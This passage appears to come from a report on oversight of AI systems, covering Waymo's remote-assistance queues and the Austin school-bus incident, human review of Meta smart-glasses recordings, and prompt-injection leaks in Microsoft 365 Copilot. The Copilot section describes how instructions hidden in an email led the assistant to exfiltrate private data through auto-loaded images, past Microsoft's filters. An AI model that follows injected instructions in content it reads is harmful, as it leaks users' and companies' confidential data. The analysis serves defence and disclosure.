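A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm the agents. The numbers in this example are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose ten agents each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. A blackout then raises incoming requests to 40 a minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A car that sends a request at that point waits 15 minutes while the agents answer those 300.

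If *a* requests arrive each minute, the agents can answer *c*, and *a* is larger than *c*, then after *t* minutes:

**requests waiting = (*a* − *c*) × *t***

**wait for a new request = (*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c***

| Requests per minute | Agents | Waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | Very few | Seconds |
| 25 | 10 | 75 | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 40 | 15 | 150 | 5 minutes |
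| 40 | 10 | 300 | 15 minutes |

At 18 requests a minute, the system seems to work well, although the agents are busy 90% of the time. At 25 requests a minute, a backlog forms and keeps growing. Cars usually send requests independently of one another, but a blackout causes many to send them at once, so a company that staffs for ordinary days can have too few agents.

The backlog also remains after the surge ends. If requests fall to 10 a minute after the first 15 minutes, the agents need another half hour to clear the 300 waiting requests.

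An average response time can hide these delays. Suppose requests normally arrive at 10 a minute and the surge happens once in a week. The extra waiting would add only about four seconds to the average across the week's roughly 100,000 requests. Waymo could truthfully report an average of "a matter of seconds" even though some cars had waited 15 minutes. To judge how the system performs in an emergency, regulators would need to know the longest waits, or the wait that only one request in a thousand exceeds.

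In a real queue, cars that resolve their own questions drop out, but a stalled car can block others and lead them to send requests too. With ten agents answering 20 requests a minute, one becomes free about every three seconds, so a car blocking an ambulance could get an answer almost at once if Waymo moved it to the front of the queue. Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage. Triage would also need a fast hotline, because agents must first learn which car is in the way.

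### The school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described the Austin failure in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The failure involved one car and one remote-assistance question.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the undivided road, where Texas law required it to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

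The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

The NTSB released this preliminary account on 3 March 2026, when it had not determined the probable cause and was still investigating all aspects of the incident. The account does not establish what the agent could see, how long the agent looked, or why the software accepted the answer. The agent may have made a careless mistake, or the picture may have been poor. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

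If the sequence of events is correct, the human check made the outcome worse. The car had already stopped, and it might well have stayed there if the person had answered "Yes" or not answered at all. In terms of the earlier formula, the person wrongly overruled a correct output, in this case by giving a wrong one-word answer to a question the software was right to ask.

Waymo's main protection against bad advice is that the software can reject it. Markey's office reasonably argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this protection. In Waymo's video, the sensors could detect the cyclist, which gave the software a reason to reject the suggested path. In Austin, the agent was answering a question that the software seemed unable to settle confidently by itself, so the software may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas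 a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car briefly. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No" to this question, or keep the car where it is until the bus moves.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, because that concern applied to Waymo's overseas staff. Waymo says it tests agents on each type of request, retrains them every six months and immediately withdraws certification from those who make mistakes. It also measures their accuracy and speed. Pressure to answer quickly could encourage errors, but no published evidence links it to this error.

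Waymo encrypts its connections, requires agents to use a physical security device when they log in, and argues that an attacker could not make a car do anything the software judged unsafe. Someone who took over an agent's account could not steer the car, but they could give it false answers. This attack is hypothetical, but one wrong answer was enough to cause the Austin incident, which is a reason to protect agents' answers as carefully as a steering control.

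### Why crash statistics miss both failures

Waymo's safety record looks very good by the measure it cites most. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes causing any injury. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are large, and if they are even roughly right, the cars have spared many people serious harm.

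An injury rate is the number of crashes that hurt someone divided by the number of miles driven. A car that stalls in front of a fire engine adds to neither number, and if the delay harms a patient or lets a fire spread, the statistics do not count that harm as a Waymo crash. The Austin car's illegal pass added a short distance to the miles driven and no injuries, so it very slightly lowered the injury rate.

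Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step out, but usually no child does. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured someone (an invented figure), a fleet could make 100 such passes and still have about a 99% chance of injuring nobody. Waymo's recall filing over these incidents reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*. A better measure than collisions would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car breaks the law. For the blackout, it would be the number of minutes that cars blocked a road or an emergency vehicle.

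Koopman made a rough calculation and found that Waymo's record of school bus violations might be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo has said that its cars do better than people in these situations. People also break this law often, as the five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin did.

Koopman also questions whether millions of past miles can predict how the cars will behave around school buses. Either the problem was new in autumn 2025, which means the earlier miles came from different software, or it was older and Waymo had not noticed it or not fixed it. Most of the reports came from Austin because the buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Cities without such cameras depend on a witness happening to film the car.

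CNN found hundreds of reported incidents involving Waymo's taxis, including cars that entered flooded streets or got in the way of emergency crews. Waymo told CNN that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*. There is a reasonable case for judging the taxis mainly by injuries, since these matter most and people drive badly too. A low injury rate is a good reason to keep the taxis on the road, but it gives Waymo and its regulators little help in finding the other problems CNN found. Lawmakers in Arizona proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed.

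### Fixes and recalls

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for hotline staff.

Cutting unnecessary requests addresses the cause of the backlog. In the invented example, halving requests from 40 to 20 a minute would stop the backlog's sustained growth without adding agents. But cutting requests also removes a human check, so safety at those intersections depends more on the driving software. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although Waymo did not say how many involved an agent or how many went badly.

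The school bus problem began before the Austin agent's mistake and mostly concerns the driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. Waymo traced some of the incidents to a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue. It finished updating the cars to fix the fault on 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall for that repair, covering 3,067 vehicles.

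Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January. On 12 January the car stopped and drove on only after the agent's answer, so an update aimed at the original fault would not necessarily have prevented that incident.

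On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software update had adequately fixed the school bus violations. The inquiry is not a finding of fault. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The update therefore did not fully solve the problem, but the cars did not necessarily get worse, because the period after the update may be longer and they may have driven more miles in it. Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

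Waymo withheld from Markey any list of incidents involving remote assistance, so the public cannot tell how many of the later incidents followed a wrong answer from an agent. Better detection of stop arms would help a car that misreads a bus, but if agents also gave wrong answers, Waymo may also need to change its prompts, its training or its rules for accepting answers.

### New rules for remote assistance

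California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, approved new regulations on 28 April 2026. They set standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also declare a zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Companies must answer these officials' calls within 30 seconds and clear such a zone within two minutes, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

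These limits directly address what went wrong in the blackout, when one response took almost an hour. But the 30-second limit applies to emergency officials' calls, not to cars' requests for help, so a backlog like the one in the example could still form. Clearing a zone in two minutes would also be difficult if the cars there were waiting for agents or blocking one another.

Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to a company whose car breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. These notices could create a record of violations that injure nobody, but only those an officer sees. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation to restrict it.

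### The California freeway restriction

California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. It had determined that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo's taxis may still use ordinary streets. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman confirmed the order to KQED for its report *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

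Two incidents led to the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 appeared to try to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo said the construction zone incident caused no injuries or collisions.

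Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. After similar incidents on 18 May, it stopped freeway trips in all its markets, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It resumed freeway trips in late July after updating the software. After the November order, it again suspended them in its other markets too, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

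These appear to be failures of the driving software rather than of remote assistance. The DMV's stated reasons concern how the cars behaved, and no published account mentions a slow or mistaken agent. A car that enters a work zone without detecting a problem would not request help, so hiring more agents would do little to prevent such failures.

Before driverless freeway trips can resume in California, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not set a date for its decision. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake without waiting for the car to send a request.

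## Human review of private recordings: Meta's smart glasses

The contractors who labelled recordings from Meta's smart glasses sometimes saw inside people's homes, whereas Waymo's remote workers look at a street for a few seconds to help a car. The more closely the contractors examined a recording, the more they saw of somebody's private life.

Meta makes the glasses with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica and sells them under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. The glasses have a camera, microphones and a voice assistant called Meta AI. *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) reports sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025.

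### From a question to a labelled image

If a wearer looks at a parking sign and asks whether they will get a ticket, the glasses take a picture, send it to Meta's servers with the spoken question, and read out the answer. The picture never appears in the wearer's gallery, but Meta keeps it, and contractors may later review and label it, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026).

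Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* describes typical labelling tasks, such as drawing a box around a sign and marking what it is. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that labellers also read transcripts to judge whether the assistant answered correctly. Developers then use the labels to train the next model.

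Meta told Engadget that photos people take for themselves, by contrast, stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them. The table combines that statement with Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) and Sunglass Hut's information sheet for shop staff, *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*. The capture light is a small white light on the frame that warns people nearby that the camera is on.

| What the wearer does | Where the recording goes | May contractors review it? | Capture light |
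|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo or video to keep | The wearer's device, plus Meta's servers for 30 days if cloud storage is on | No, according to Meta, unless the wearer shares it | On |
| Asks Meta AI about something in view | Meta's servers | Yes, unless the wearer turns off storage (possible since September 2026) | Off, except on glasses from 2023 |
| Starts a live session, in which the assistant keeps watching | Meta's servers | Yes, with the same exception | On |
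| Speaks to the assistant | Meta's servers | Yes | Does not apply |

### Why developers review real use

Real wearers mumble, point the camera at the wrong thing or ask about a label in a dark cupboard, while people in a test usually hold objects in good light and ask clear questions. The developer may not learn that a model fails in real conditions unless somebody looks at what the camera recorded.

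Meta gives a similar reason for reviewing speech. Its privacy policy, quoted by Engadget, calls human reviewers "particularly helpful in identifying voice interactions that machines are likely to misinterpret". Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* gives the example of a reviewer checking whether the glasses took a photo when the wearer asked for one.

This is a good reason for somebody to review some real requests. It does not establish how many they need to review, or whether a person labelling a lamp has to see the rest of the bedroom. A similar dispute arose in 2019, when, according to UploadVR, journalists revealed that contractors for Apple and Amazon had heard intimate conversations through the Siri and Alexa voice assistants.

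### What Meta disclosed and what wearers could switch off

Meta did tell users about human review. Its general terms warned that it would review what they shared with its AI "in some cases" (quoted in Business Standard, 2026). The policy for the glasses gave more detail, but only about voice. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* quotes a passage in which Meta explained that "trained reviewers" process recordings and transcripts of speech and that it shares this data with outside companies. The passage did not mention images or video, or how much material people review. A careful reader might have concluded that strangers could hear their questions without realizing that they could also see footage of the room.

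The settings offered little more protection. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reports that Meta emailed owners in April 2025 to say that the assistant's use of the camera would stay on unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command. Meta also removed the option to stop storing voice recordings, although Engadget found that wearers in the European Union still had it. Meta can keep recordings for up to a year, or 90 days if the assistant was activated by accident, according to Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026). Wearers can delete them sooner manually.

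News reports differ on whether wearers had agreed to have their images reviewed. Fortune (2026) said the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, whereas UploadVR reported that Meta gave users no way to opt out. The confusion may come from an option in the app to share "Additional Data", which Meta says does not cover photos and videos. UploadVR's account fits better with later events, because Meta introduced an opt-out in September 2026 and probably would not have done so if wearers already had one.

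### What the workers in Nairobi described

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published an investigation into Sama, an outsourcing company whose staff in Nairobi, Kenya, labelled data for Meta. The reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), though some may not have handled recordings from the glasses.

Workers described watching people undress, use the toilet and have sex. Some had seen bank cards and financial documents. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one told the newspapers. Another recalled a man who left his glasses recording in a bedroom before his wife came in and undressed. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) quotes a worker who did not think the people in such videos knew about the recording, "because if they knew they wouldn't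 be recording".

These scenes are very different from a wearer asking about a parking sign. A live session that the wearer forgot to end could produce a recording like the one in the bedroom, but the workers' accounts do not show how that recording reached them. If Meta is right that it never sends private gallery videos for review, the wearer had either used an AI feature or shared the video in some other way.

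Meta told the BBC that it filters data before contractors see it, for example by blurring faces. According to MediaLaws, the workers said that the blurring frequently failed. Without a published failure rate, it is unclear how often this happened. Blurring would also do little about the scenes that disturbed the workers most, such as people undressing, because it hides only the face. In its statement to Engadget, Meta promised only to take steps "to help prevent identifying information from being reviewed", which is a narrower aim than keeping intimate recordings away from reviewers.

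Meta acknowledges the human review. The evidence for what reviewers saw and how often the blurring failed comes from interviews with workers. Several workers gave similar accounts, which makes those accounts more credible, but interviews cannot show how common the recordings they described were among everything Sama labelled.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, and on 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama rejected, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. The timing suggests that the publicity played a part. Ending the contract stopped Sama's access but not human review. In August, Meta told Engadget that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its assistant.

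Regulators in Britain and Kenya began inquiries. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the UK Information Commissioner's Office called the allegations "concerning" and said it would ask Meta how it complied with data protection law. *The Guardian* published a further investigation on 6 August 2026. Gizchina's summary repeats the central point that human reviewers can see some images sent to Meta AI.

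### The lawsuits

Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, who had bought the glasses, sued Meta and Luxottica in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. They seek to represent all US buyers. They allege that the slogan "Designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled customers, that buyers could not use the AI features without exposing their recordings to review, and that Meta's terms did not explain this properly.

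MediaLaws points out that the lawsuit began as a consumer protection case. The main question was whether Meta's advertising deceived buyers, so a court could have ruled for the plaintiffs without deciding whether human review itself invades privacy. The plaintiffs asked for money and a court order making the companies correct their advertising. The Swedish investigation was the only journalism they cited, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm what the workers saw.

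By May, an amended complaint had raised the number of named plaintiffs in the case from two to 19. Buyers in two related cases also sued Sama, as the *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026) and the *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. complaint* (2026) show. According to Komando, more than 70 people had sued by November.

*‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that on 31 August the lawyers in the Bartone case added people who had never owned the glasses but had been recorded by wearers. This changes the case substantially because bystanders bought nothing and relied on no slogan, so their complaint has to be about the recording and what Meta did with it. The plaintiffs argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports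 that they put the number of bystanders in the "millions". That is plausible given the glasses' large sales, but the number whose images a contractor viewed could be far smaller.

Meta's reply to Hong was "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them." The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

### The September 2026 opt-out

In late September, Meta introduced a way to keep images from the assistant's camera out of training, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. Meta says that if a wearer turns off the setting, called "Store visual data from AI experiences", it will not store the images, train on them or let people view them, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). Visual reminders are the only feature Meta warns may suffer.

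In their March complaint, the plaintiffs argued that anyone unwilling to accept human review was left with "a $299 to $799 pair of sunglass frames". The new setting largely resolves that objection for future images, but it also weakens any defence that human review was unavoidable, because the assistant can evidently answer most questions about a picture without Meta keeping it.

The opt-out does not cover images that Meta has already processed, voice recordings, or anything that users share with the assistant through Messenger or Instagram. It also does not cover metadata, which includes the AI's text descriptions of images. A description such as "a woman undressing beside a bed" (an invented example) would preserve the most private part of a picture after Meta had discarded the picture itself.

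Storage also continues unless the wearer turns it off. Many people never change default settings, and some owners will not know this one exists.

Senator Edward Markey, who had also questioned Waymo, and Senator Ron Wyden opened an inquiry on 29 October. Their letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders", as quoted in Mangalam's *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (2026). They asked whether bystanders can ever have their data deleted. They also asked whether Meta had examined the product's effects on human rights and tested its safety, according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026). The senators gave Meta until 25 November to answer.

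### Consent from wearers, bystanders and reviewers

Wearers at least have an account, a set of terms and now a storage setting, but Engadget notes that Meta does not make human review clear when they use an AI feature. If a warning appeared before every question, people would soon dismiss it automatically, as happened with coding agents' permission prompts. A plain choice during setup would probably work better, and Meta now offers the storage setting during setup.

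Bystanders have none of these protections. Sunglass Hut's information sheet makes wearers responsible for getting consent before they take a photo or video. This is reasonable for an ordinary photo, where "do you mind?" covers most of what matters. But when a question to the assistant includes an image, the wearer would have to explain that Meta may store the image, show it to a contractor and train a model on it. Few wearers could explain this without understanding it themselves.

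The capture light does not solve the problem either. In *Bystander Privacy*, Meta said the light would stay off while the camera served an AI feature, except on the 2023 glasses, whose design did not allow this. Meta's reason was that people would stop noticing a light that blinked too often, a sensible concern that closely resembles approval fatigue. But for single photos and questions, the light therefore warns bystanders about pictures that Meta says it does not review and stays off for pictures that it may review.

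Meta justified the difference by the wearer's intent. Someone who photographs a restaurant may share the picture, whereas someone who asks for a translation of the menu only wants help. This justification omits Meta's own use of the menu picture. Instead of the light, Meta offered bystanders the safeguard of "removing key identifiable information", which the workers in Nairobi said was unreliable. Live sessions are an exception because the light stays on throughout, according to the later information sheet for shop staff.

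Deleting a bystander's data on request would be difficult even if Meta wanted to. The bystander has no account linked to the image and probably does not know who recorded it. Meta could search its stored images for the person's face, but that would require facial recognition, which senators had already objected to in a March letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The search would also fail on images where the blurring had worked. Automatically deleting all such images after a short time would protect bystanders without Meta having to identify them.

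The reviewers agreed to label data, but not necessarily to watch strangers have sex. According to SAN's *You’re not the only one seeing what you record*, workers told the Swedish newspapers that employees who complained about the review process soon lost their jobs. If that is true, it is also a problem for the people in the recordings, because a reviewer is often the first person to find out that a filter has failed, and one who fears dismissal has good reason not to report it.

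### Why accuracy figures omit the exposure

The assistant's accuracy does not change when a contractor watches a recording of somebody undressing. But the contractor's labels may make the next model more accurate, so a company can report better performance partly because people saw more private recordings.

A measure of exposure would need other figures:

**private recordings seen = recordings sent for review × share that are private × (1 − share of private recordings the filter removes)**

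In a hypothetical example, a company selects a million recordings for review, one in 1,000 is private, and a filter removes 90% of the private ones. Reviewers still see 100 private recordings. If the filter removes no harmless recordings, its decisions are 99.99% accurate even though it misses one private recording in ten, because nearly all the recordings are harmless.

Meta's policy did not disclose how much data people review, so outsiders cannot make this calculation for the glasses. Meta could collect much of the missing information by giving reviewers a button to report a private recording or a visible face. An independent auditor could then check a small sample, since reviewers may not report everything.

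### Safeguards and what they cost in data quality

Any company that studies how people use its product has to balance monitoring against privacy. Wearers have the most privacy if the glasses or their phone can answer questions about an image without sending it anywhere. Contractors then have no images to review, but the developer also loses the failed examples that would help it fix errors. It could still collect simple counts, such as how often wearers repeat a question. A model small enough to run on a phone may also give worse answers.

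A less drastic option is to run only the filter on the phone, so that it discards pictures that probably contain nudity before anything reaches the company. It would also discard some harmless pictures, perhaps of beaches or skin rashes, so the assistant would improve more slowly on questions about such pictures.

Whether a recording remains useful after redaction (blurring or removing part of it) depends on the task. Blurring faces barely affects a picture of a parking sign, but blurring text makes it useless. Bank cards and letters are harder, because a blind wearer may want the assistant to read the same details that a labeller should not see. A developer could replace the real numbers with invented ones, which would keep the layout for training. But software would have to find the numbers first, and it would miss some, as it appears to have missed faces.

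Reviewing a smaller sample exposes proportionately fewer private recordings, but makes rare faults harder to find. Suppose the assistant makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 requests. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about ten examples. A sample of 10,000 would contain one on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Developers can find more faults in a small sample by choosing requests that the wearer repeated or complained about, but this method misses wrong answers that the wearer believed, which may be the most harmful.

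Limiting access reduces data quality the least. Sama's workers said they could not bring personal devices into the office, according to Business Standard. Such a rule makes recordings harder to copy, but reviewers still see them. Showing reviewers only part of an image would help more. A reviewer can label a lamp without seeing the bed next to it, but may need the whole image to judge whether the assistant answered a question correctly.

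Asking wearers for permission before human review gives them the most control. Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in after the 2019 reports, while Google lets users of its Gemini assistant opt out, according to UploadVR. An opt-in system collects fewer recordings, and the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Engadget notes that camera features are especially useful to blind and partially sighted people, so they may have more of their lives recorded. If many of them decline, the developer loses examples from the people who depend most on correct answers. If they agree, their consent would not protect the bystanders in their pictures.

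Paid volunteers could fill part of this gap by recording everyday tasks in places where everyone in view has agreed to take part. These recordings would be tidier than real life, so they could not replace real requests entirely. A developer could use them for most of its training and keep a small, opt-in sample of real requests to find what the recordings missed. With a filter on the phone and quick deletion, this approach would expose far fewer people than reviewing images by default, and the developer would still learn about many of the assistant's mistakes.

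## Data leaks from an office assistant: Microsoft 365 Copilot

An office assistant can leak private data without anyone in the company deciding to share it, even while an attentive user reads its answer. This differs from Meta's case, in which the company itself sent private recordings to its contractors.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, including Outlook and Teams. An employee can ask it to summarise the week's emails or find out what colleagues decided about a project, and it searches the company's material for the answer. It had 15 million paid seats by February 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

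Two failures put company data at risk without making Copilot's answers look wrong. EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers disclosed in June 2025, could have let an outsider take company data while an employee used Copilot normally. In early 2026, Copilot summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential and had set it to exclude.

### What Copilot can read

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, the software searches for relevant material and passes it, with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Ravia heads the research group that found EchoLeak. The group, then called Aim Labs, is now part of the security company Cato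 Networks.

The search uses the employee's own permissions, so Copilot can read the emails and files that the employee can read, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public evidence. A junior employee therefore can't use it to open the chief executive's mailbox. But employees may have access to far more than they ever look at. If someone shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company five years ago and forgot about it, Copilot may find it in seconds when an employee asks about pay, even though nobody has come across it since.

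Copilot also reads incoming mail, so anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to the material it searches, alongside internal email such as messages from the finance director.

### Why a model can treat an email as an instruction

Most conventional programs keep data and instructions separate. An address book can display a contact called "Delete everything" without deleting anything, because it treats the name only as text.

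A language model receives the developer's rules, the employee's question and the retrieved emails as one long sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give their rules more weight. However, the model generates its response from the whole sequence, and neither measure guarantees that it will ignore a request inside an email. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) treats prompt injection as evidence that many AI systems do not reliably distinguish data from instructions. It recommends that software outside the model decide which actions to authorise.

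Malicious emails are hard to filter out because ordinary emails often contain instructions too, such as "Please send me the latest figures by Friday." Ravia notes that the instructions in the EchoLeak demonstration could easily pass for instructions to the email's recipient. Reddy and Gujral contrast this with attacks that insert database commands through a web form. A developer can require a form entry to fit a strict format, but an email can contain any sentence.

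An assistant that follows a stranger's instruction can leak data only if the data also has a way out. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta". Copilot needs to read private files and incoming email to do much of its job, so the outgoing channel is the easiest of the three for Microsoft to restrict.

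### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a work question, it could follow the instructions and write private information into its response in a form that the employee's software would send to the attacker.

This was a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the employee only had to use Copilot normally and did not have to click a link or open an attachment. Software that displays an answer may load images in it automatically, and the request for an image can carry information to an outside server. An earlier Copilot leak, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, required the user to click a link, so a cautious employee could have avoided it.

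Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another for outside links, and a rule that limited where images could come from. The researchers got past all three. Reddy and Gujral write that these defences failed under "modest adversarial pressure". That probably understates the work involved, since the researchers had to combine several weaknesses, one of which they had to search through Microsoft's services to find.

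The attack could have leaked anything in the model's context when it wrote the answer, but not everything the employee could open. Ravia lists the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. How much was exposed would have depended on the employee's question. One about a merger, for example, might have exposed the merger documents. The attacker could not choose the question, although the researchers showed that one email could turn up in searches on many topics.

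Even a careful employee would have had almost no chance of noticing the leak. Reddy and Gujral explain that the employee would have seen a broken link or image at most, and that the attacker could also stop Copilot from citing the malicious email. The employee could have checked every fact in the answer and found them all correct. A reviewer who can see the harmful material has a better chance. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 2026 test in which a human reviewer stopped an agent's malicious contribution.

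Ravia knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, listed it as not exploited and said that customers did not need to do anything.

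INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists the 9.3 score, which counts as critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave a lower score of 7.5, which counts as high. The lower score is still based on an attack that requires no account and no unusual action by the user, and that causes a serious loss of confidentiality. Both scores rate how severe an attack could be and don't show whether one took place.

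Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, Ravia reports. Neither Ravia's account nor the advisory explains how Microsoft determined this, and a leak that resembled an image loading would be easy to overlook. Microsoft's answer is still plausible, because the attack took specialist work to develop and the researchers kept it private until after the fix. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked against a product in use, not because criminals used it.

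### Further leaks after the fix

Fixing EchoLeak did not remove the underlying weakness. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Copilot, which the same research group had found. An attacker again needed only to send an email, which the employee did not have to open. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. A documented block on outgoing traffic also failed. Cato knew of no real-world attacks.

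Another leak, SearchLeak, required one click. The Next Web reports that it could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after a user followed a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. Security training often teaches people to check the address before they click, but this link would have looked safe to anyone who did.

| Leak | What the user had to do | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
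| Leak found in February 2024 | Click a link in Copilot's answer | Fixed in July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Use Copilot normally | Fixed in May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link to a Microsoft address | Rated critical in June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three leaks) | Use Copilot normally | Fixed between September and November 2026 |

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to be harsh. But the three new leaks found in Copilot more than a year after the EchoLeak fix support its criticism.

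A more thorough remedy would keep strangers' emails away from private files. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user asks. This would block the route that EchoLeak used, but a salesperson who asked about a client might get an answer that ignored the client's emails.

Reddy and Gujral also expect that requiring human approval of outside content would block most stages of such an attack, but they did not test this. Frequent requests could cause the same approval fatigue as coding agents' prompts, and the employee would need to recognise a malicious email that Microsoft's filter had missed.

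### The confidential-email fault

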